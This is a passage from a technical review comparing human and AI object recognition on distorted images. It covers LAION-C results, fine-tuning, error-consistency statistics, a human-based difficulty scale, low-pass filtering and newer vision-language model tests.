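| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 41.1 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

On mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, the best people and the best models are within five points of each other. People beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model leads the best person by 18 to 41 points.

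GPT-4o and Gemini both did better than the average person overall but worse than the best people. They did worse than the average person on mosaics and glitches, and some of their mistakes look strange to people. For example, Gemini labelled a mildly distorted fish as a dog and cited its head and front legs as the reason. Both were more accurate than the average person on stickers, but when they got a sticker image wrong, they had usually named something on the stickers.

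The gap remains for older kinds of model. Six CNNs trained only on standard ImageNet average 23%, less than half the human score. Five models pretrained with CLIP's method on 400 million or two billion web images average 50%, slightly above the human score.

However, the scores don't show that a model needs web-scale data. A base-sized vision transformer trained on 14 million images reaches 47.1%, level with people and ahead of two models pretrained on two billion. The two best models, at 67.5% and 66.8%, were pretrained on only 30 and 38 million images. They belong to the EVA family, transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. The features they learned to fill in came from CLIP models, so they benefited indirectly from web-scale data. The models also differ in size and other details, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the differences in their scores.

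Li and colleagues suggest that some models may cope well with covered objects because they learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The sticker results fit this idea. None of the five CLIP-pretrained models matches the average person on stickers, but both EVA models and two similarly trained BEiT-v2 models do. However, the BEiT-v2 models get only about 11% to 12% right on geometric shapes, far below people, so this training is evidently not enough to make a model robust to every kind of covering.

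### What fine-tuning recovered

Low accuracy on a distorted picture could mean that too little of the object is left for anyone to recognise. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs distorted in the same six ways.

| Distortion | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
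|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to identify the category. The effect is most striking at the strongest level of vertical lines, where accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. On the strongest mosaics, it rose from 15% to only 48%, so some of those images may have lost too much. The researchers suspect the same of the strongest sticker images. (The paper's figures for individual strengths don't match its averages for stickers and geometric shapes, so only the averages are safe to use for these two.)

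Li and colleagues think the fine-tuned model probably achieved its scores with features that people would not use, so the result does not mean that a person could learn to recognise the same images. They treat the scores as an upper limit that ordinary models should not be expected to reach. They also ask others not to train on LAION-C, because its images would then no longer be out-of-distribution.

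### Are the distortions new to web-trained models?

LAION-C was designed to contain distortions that models have not encountered, but the evidence that it does is mostly indirect. The paper's most direct evidence, a search of LAION, shows that the older distortions in ImageNet-C appear on the web. The paper reports no such search for LAION-C's distortions.

Li and colleagues also take LAION-C's difficulty as a sign that it is further from the training data than ImageNet-C. Models found it much harder, even with ImageNet-C reduced to the same 16 categories. But pictures can be hard to recognise even when they resemble the training data. The mildest stickers already cover about 66% of the object and the strongest about 92%, which would make recognition difficult even for a model that had seen thousands of similar pictures. The researchers also tuned the distortion strengths to be difficult,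 so the low scores are partly a product of the design. And if difficulty did indicate distance from the training data, the checkerboard would hardly count as out-of-distribution for the CLIP-pretrained model that gets 98.6% right.

The remaining argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how different two collections of images are. A trained network, in this case a CLIP model, turns every image into a list of features. For each collection, one then computes the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together:

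FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two collections with the same averages and covariances have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is less like the web as a whole. It can't show that the web lacks such images, because the formula compares entire collections. A million photo mosaics in LAION would barely change the averages over hundreds of millions of images. Yet the experiments on drawings suggest that a model can learn a style from a modest share of its training images. The paper also gives no distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs, which would show how much of the 70 and the 40 comes from the distortions.

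Some of the distortions resemble images found on the web. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the researchers based their glitches on a publicly available program, though they made the effect more intense than in earlier work. Bent vertical strokes seem much less likely to appear there. The large gain from fine-tuning on them also suggests that the LAION-trained model had not learned to handle them.

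LAION-C's distortions are therefore probably rarer in web training data than ImageNet-C's, but some may still appear there. A stronger test would be to search the training data for similar images, remove them and retrain the model, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for drawings. Researchers have also begun to use the distortions elsewhere. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, applies them to other image collections to test models that adapt while in use.

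### The best model against the best person

The study's main comparison between people and machines uses the most accurate model and the most accurate person in each condition. Li and colleagues chose this because the older networks they had included would lower the models' average. This is a fair reason, since the average depends on which models are included.

Picking the best creates a different problem, because the top score in a group tends to rise with the number of candidates, even if nobody's ability changes. There were dozens of models but only about six people per distortion, so the models had more chances to produce a high score. The best model can also differ between distortions. Among the 16 models with detailed scores, an EVA model is best on stickers and a CLIP-pretrained one on the checkerboard. Picking the best model for each distortion gives an average of 70.5%, three points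 higher than any single model achieved.

Chance also raises the best human score. Suppose six people would each get half of the images right in the long run. If each saw only 60 images, the best score among them would typically be about 58%. Luck affects the models' scores far less, because each model classified 4,368 images per condition. So the comparison favours machines because the best one was picked from a larger group, but it also favours people because each saw so few images. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

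The overall score of 55.2% for the "best person" in the table has to combine the results of several people, because each participant saw only two distortions.

Machine-learning researchers know this problem from comparing methods. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) concludes that training several models with each of two methods and comparing the best from each is unsuitable for deciding which method is better. The definition of "best" matters a great deal for people too. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of visual puzzles, the average person solved 64% of the harder set within three attempts, but for 99% of those puzzles at least one participant found the solution. Some vision studies avoid the issue by comparing each model with the human average, as *Physion* (2021), a study of physical prediction, planned to do.

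On LAION-C, the best model scores 15 points higher than the best person, but the average person scores six points higher than the average model. People do better on average with mosaics, glitches, vertical lines and stickers, while models do better with geometric shapes and the checkerboard. Only seven of the 16 models beat the average person overall, one of them by a tenth of a point.

Comparing the average person with the same strong model on every distortion is more informative. The smaller of the two EVA models beats the average person on all six distortions, by about 3 points on mosaics, 7 on glitches, 12 on stickers, 15 on vertical lines and more than 40 on the other two. The lead on mosaics is small enough to depend on which six people took part, but the overall lead of 20 points is too large for that. The model was chosen after the results were known, but this matters little because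 its scores are based on so many images.

LAION-C thus gives good evidence that at least one model is more robust than a typical student to these six distortions. It doesn't show that models in general are, and the best of six students is a poor stand-in for the best human observers. In the paper's summary for general readers, Li and colleagues are more cautious than in the abstract, describing the best models as "approaching or even beating human-level performance".

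### Background pixels

The models' largest leads may come partly from recognising the background. At the strongest distortion level, geometric shapes cover about 93% of the object and stickers about 92%. Li and colleagues think the models very probably use background pixels as well as the visible parts of the object. For example, a patch of water between the stickers might be enough to suggest a fish.

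The study did not test this directly. Researchers could place the objects on unrelated backgrounds before adding the distortions and see whether the models lose their lead. If they did, their high scores on covered objects would reflect knowledge of where objects usually appear more than object recognition.

Familiar backgrounds may also have helped the models. The distorted photographs come from ImageNet, and all 16 vision models in the detailed results trained on ImageNet photographs at some stage, so the backgrounds were in-distribution for them even if the distortions were not. The models could have learned which backgrounds go with which categories in that collection, whereas the students had to rely on what they knew of the world. GPT-4o and Gemini did much worse than the EVA models on covered objects, which would fit this explanation, although they differ from EVA in many other ways.

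Background pixels are a less obvious explanation for how well networks do on the checkerboard, because the checkerboard leaves the whole object in view. Li and colleagues suggest that transformers do well because they process a picture in patches and can extract information from light and dark patches separately. But a large CNN pretrained on LAION also scored 77%, well above the best person, so patches can't be the only reason. Exact pixel values may also help networks here, as they may with low-contrast pictures.

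Error consistency between models and people on LAION-C peaked at about 0.45. Li and colleagues therefore regard the models' methods as superhuman and no longer see higher accuracy as progress towards humanlike vision.

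## 2025 to 2026: do models and people fail on the same images?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. This mattered less before 2021, when models missed many pictures that people recognised. Now that the best models match or beat people on most image sets, comparing their errors provides the main evidence on whether machines recognise objects the way people do.

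### Errors on LAION-C

Li and colleagues measured error consistency between their vision models and the students who took the LAION-C test. They report a range of 0 to 0.4 in the text but 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. They note that older models had similar values on the 2021 images and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike.

The data support this conclusion only weakly. Each test image has one human response, so nobody can calculate how often two people would fail on the same LAION-C images. A kappa of 0.4 could be far below the agreement between two people or close to it.

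The most accurate models' low kappas are also partly a result of their accuracy, because a large gap in accuracy between a model and people limits how high kappa can be. On the luminance checkerboard, the larger EVA model gets 97.2% right and the average person 53.1%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.06, even if the model recognises every picture that people recognise.

### A difficulty scale based on people

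Xu and colleagues returned to the 2021 data with a different objection, that benchmarks measure each distortion by its own settings. These settings, such as blur width or contrast percentage, can't be compared with one another. The researchers replaced them with a single scale that measures how far a distortion lowers human accuracy.

They first convert each accuracy a into a logit:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

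Accuracies on undistorted photographs crowd together just below 100%, and the logit spreads them out. A drop from 90% to 80% changes the logit by 0.81, about twice as much as a drop from 55% to 45%. The difficulty score is then an effect size known as Glass's delta:

score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

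The study has 28 accuracies for undistorted photographs, with a mean logit of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. A mean logit of 2.14 corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Suppose that four people each recognise half of the pictures at some level of blur. Their mean logit is 0, so the score is (0 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −7.6. The same calculation gives these scores for other accuracies:

| Human accuracy | Difficulty score |
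|---|---|
| 89% | about 0 |
| 80% | −2.7 |
| 50% | −7.6 |
| 20% | −12.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −17.3 |

Pictures that look nothing alike can have similar scores. For example, one level each of blur, high-pass filtering and the first eidolon distortion lower human accuracy by similar amounts.

Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to all the scores, and four curves scored best on two statistical criteria. They call the resulting ranges reference (little or no loss), near-OOD (a moderate loss), far-OOD (a large loss) and extreme-OOD (guessing). The extreme range consists of the 11 conditions, out of 65, in which people did no better than chance. At the other end, seven conditions, including sketches and pictures rotated by 90 degrees, did not differ significantly from undistorted photographs. The far range is the least clearly defined because its few conditions are spread over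 a wide stretch of the scale.

The scale also predicts which mistakes people make. They confused categories in more similar ways across two conditions of similar difficulty than across two conditions with the same type of distortion.

### Giving the same wrong answer

Because error consistency doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, Xu and colleagues added misclassification agreement, which looks only at the images that both observers got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong answer:

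misclassification agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of these joint errors in which the two answers match. "Expected" is the share that would match by chance, given how often each observer wrongly chooses each category. For example, if a person and a model both fail on the same 20 images and give the same wrong answer on eight, the observed share is 40%. If the expected share is 10%, misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33.

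The two measures can diverge. At 5% contrast, people agree closely on which pictures they can recognise, but two people who fail on the same picture rarely give the same answer, presumably because the picture is too faint to suggest any particular one. Mild noise and mild blur produce about the same error consistency among people, but noise leads them to the same wrong answer much more often than blur does.

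Among people, both measures fall as images get harder, and misclassification agreement falls faster. Xu and colleagues suggest that errors under mild distortion come mostly from ambiguity in the image, which misleads everyone similarly, while errors under strong distortion depend more on the individual viewer.

### Which models come closest to people

To compare models across conditions, Xu and colleagues averaged each model's two scores for agreement with people, then divided by the same average for pairs of people. A ratio of 1 means the model's errors resemble a person's as much as another person's do.

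| Range of difficulty | Order of model families |
|---|---|
| Near-OOD | VLMs and CNNs ahead of ViTs |
| Far-OOD | VLMs and ViTs ahead of CNNs |

VLMs were the only family that ranked near the top for humanlike errors under both mild and strong distortion. Under strong blur and noise, the error consistency between CNNs and people fell almost to zero. ViTs were often more accurate than CNNs on clear pictures, but they made the least humanlike errors of the three families under mild distortion. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and ViTs, but the abstract and results both give the order used here.

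Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the CNNs did well under mild distortion. Texture and shape usually point to the same object, so observers who rely on texture will often agree with observers who rely on shape. People may also use texture when it is visible. Strong distortion removes fine texture, which would hurt CNNs more than ViTs because ViTs depend on texture less.

The comparison doesn't isolate architecture, however. All the CNNs and most of the ViTs were trained on standard ImageNet, while the CLIP models learned from captioned web images. The lead of the VLMs may therefore come from their training data, their captions or both, and the researchers themselves leave open how much of the pattern is due to training. (They also count EfficientNet, a convolutional network with a larger training set, among the ViTs.)

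No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other on the combined measure. Some came fairly close on misclassification agreement under mild distortion, so when these models and people failed on the same picture, they often gave the same wrong answer. They differed more in which pictures they failed on.

The conditions include sketches and stylized photographs but not silhouettes, edge drawings or cue-conflict images, which are three of the five sets on which people still did better than models in 2021. The rankings therefore apply mainly to distorted photographs.

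### What pooling does to a score

A benchmark that combines easy and hard conditions into one score can hide the reversal between CNNs and ViTs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A's kappa with people is 0.40 under mild distortion and 0.05 under strong distortion, while model B's is 0.20 and 0.25. Both average 0.225 if the two conditions count equally, but a benchmark with three mild levels and one strong level would rank A first, and a benchmark with one mild level and three strong levels would rank B first.

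Including unrecognisable images makes the gap between people and models look smaller. When everyone is guessing, kappa is close to zero between any two observers, so these conditions pull all the averages towards zero. The 20% cutoff used for the main 2021 scores avoids this problem.

Pooling answers to easy and hard images before calculating kappa can be even more misleading. If a person and a model each get 95% of the easy images right and 15% of the hard ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group, kappa is zero in each group. But a single kappa calculated across equal numbers of easy and hard images is about 0.65, because both the person and the model do well on the easy images and badly on the hard ones.

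The 2021 benchmark calculates kappa separately for each condition and then averages the results, so differences in difficulty between conditions don't inflate it. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues describe collecting all the human responses in one list and calculating each model's kappa against it. If that list mixes the five strengths of distortion, as it seems to, some of the agreement only reflects that stronger distortions are harder for both people and models. The similar kappa ranges on LAION-C and the 2021 images would then not be evidence that newer models are as humanlike as older ones.

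### Which differences are statistically reliable

Klein and colleagues interpret kappa as the share of images on which one observer copies another's result (right or wrong), assuming that the copier answers independently on the rest and that both have the same overall accuracy. So a kappa of 0.28 is what one would get if a model copied a person's result on 28% of the images.

Estimating that share takes a lot of data. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 images, as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 data. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%.

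In the paper's resampling of the 2021 results, the gap between people and models was reliable, but differences between models next to each other in the ranking were not. The overall order was fairly stable, though. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the published ranking and the resampled ones. That means about 94% of pairs kept their order, although the paper gives 88%, which doesn't fit its own definition of tau. Scores for a single distortion are much less certain than the overall average.

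Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by similarity to the brain and human behaviour, uses the same human data. A CLIP-trained transformer came first there too, but any of the top ten models could have been second. These intervals are rougher because Brain-Score doesn't store models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues had to simulate them.

### Blurring the picture for the model

In February 2026, Wolff, Klein and colleagues showed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that simply blurring the test images raised error consistency more than years of new models had. They blurred the images before a large CLIP model, trained on two billion LAION images, classified them, and compared its errors with those of people who had seen the sharper originals. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, well above the previous record of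 0.31, set by the image generator Imagen. This roughly halved the gap between the model's consistency with people and people's consistency with each other. Blurring also raised the model's shape bias.

The idea came from Imagen, which shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking the pictures to that size and enlarging them again gave the CLIP model an error consistency of 0.35. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the loss of fine detail largely explains Imagen's humanlike errors, which Jaini and colleagues had linked to generative training. Lost detail can't be the full explanation for generators in general, because Stable Diffusion and Parti work with larger pictures and still have a shape bias above 90%, though their errors are less humanlike than Imagen's.

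Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring works because people don't see the fine detail either. The eye's optics blur an image slightly, and people are less sensitive to fine patterns when they see an image only briefly. The amount of blur that worked best roughly matched published measurements of human sensitivity at short viewing times.

The score of 0.37 is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the blur strength by testing several on the benchmark's own images. Before blurring, the model's accuracy was 78%, above the human average. Blurring presumably lowered it, and a closer match in accuracy makes a higher kappa possible. Still, the gain of 0.09 is about three times Imagen's lead over the 2021 CLIP model, and it required no retraining.

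### Newer vision-language models

Xu's study did not include current chat assistants. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, 23 of them commercial systems, on 80 silhouettes from the Tübingen laboratory. Ten people had classified the same silhouettes for the original texture study.

Thirty-four of the 45 models recognised silhouettes more accurately than people did. This is a large change from 2021, when people still beat every model on silhouettes and four other image sets. However, the human answers still come from a brief glance at each image. More accurate models did not reliably make more humanlike errors. Ranking the models by accuracy and by error consistency with people gave opposite orders for 37% of all pairs, and 30 of the 34 models that beat people were less consistent with people's errors than two people were with each other's. SigLIP, for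 example, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and almost reached the human level of error consistency.

The other four, all commercial systems, matched or exceeded the error consistency between two people, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. This is a limited exception to Xu's finding that no model reaches the human level. The study used eighty images, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people because the interval for Claude's score includes the human value. Silhouettes are also one of the five image sets on which accuracy and humanlike errors had risen together in 2021, and the study included none of the twelve on which they had not.

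Matching the average agreement between two people is also slightly easier than being indistinguishable from a person. Lapses of attention lower the agreement between people, so a model that always gave the majority answer would agree with each person more than people agree with one another.

A model that makes humanlike errors on silhouettes may not give humanlike answers on other tests. The models ranked quite differently on Athreya and Malladi's three other tests, which involved grouping colours and objects. Evidence from outside object recognition is also mixed. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), five VLMs misjudged which dot a line would hit, much as people do, and answered correctly in only 2 of 299 trials. In *Shape vs. Context* (2026), however, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the boundary between two similar Japanese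 characters in a different place from people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) suggests that when recent models describe scenes, they sometimes rely on different parts of the picture from those people use.

### Do different errors matter?

Xu and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as a sign that models use different visual information from people. One person's failure on a distorted picture predicts another person's failure better than it predicts a model's, so people must share something that models lack. The errors that Ollikka and colleagues found on objects in unusual poses fit this interpretation. The blurring experiment also supports it, but makes the difference look less profound. If removing fine detail halves the gap, much of it may come from detail that the network receives and people can't see in a fifth of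 a second, rather than from a different way of recognising objects.

Another view is that it matters little if models and people make different errors, as long as the models make few. Li and colleagues come closest to this view, calling it "reassuring" that the best models cope with unexpected distortions even though their errors differ from people's. They argue that these models combine several cues, so losing one no longer makes them fail. The effect of accuracy on kappa also weakens the case for the first view.

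A person can catch more of a model's errors when the two tend to fail on different images. Suppose, for example, that each is wrong on 10% of images. With a kappa of 0.28, both would be wrong on about 35 images in 1,000. Two people with the same error rate and a kappa of 0.45 would both be wrong on about 50.

This benefit disappears when nobody checks the model's answers. Xu and colleagues argue that people can anticipate and accept humanlike mistakes more easily than mistakes no person would make. They also point out that human accuracy varies less across distortions, whereas a model may do very well on one and fail badly on another. For example, the larger BEiT-v2 model matches the average person on LAION-C overall (47.7% against 47.0%) but scores very low on geometric shapes, and an engineer who looked only at the average would miss this failure.
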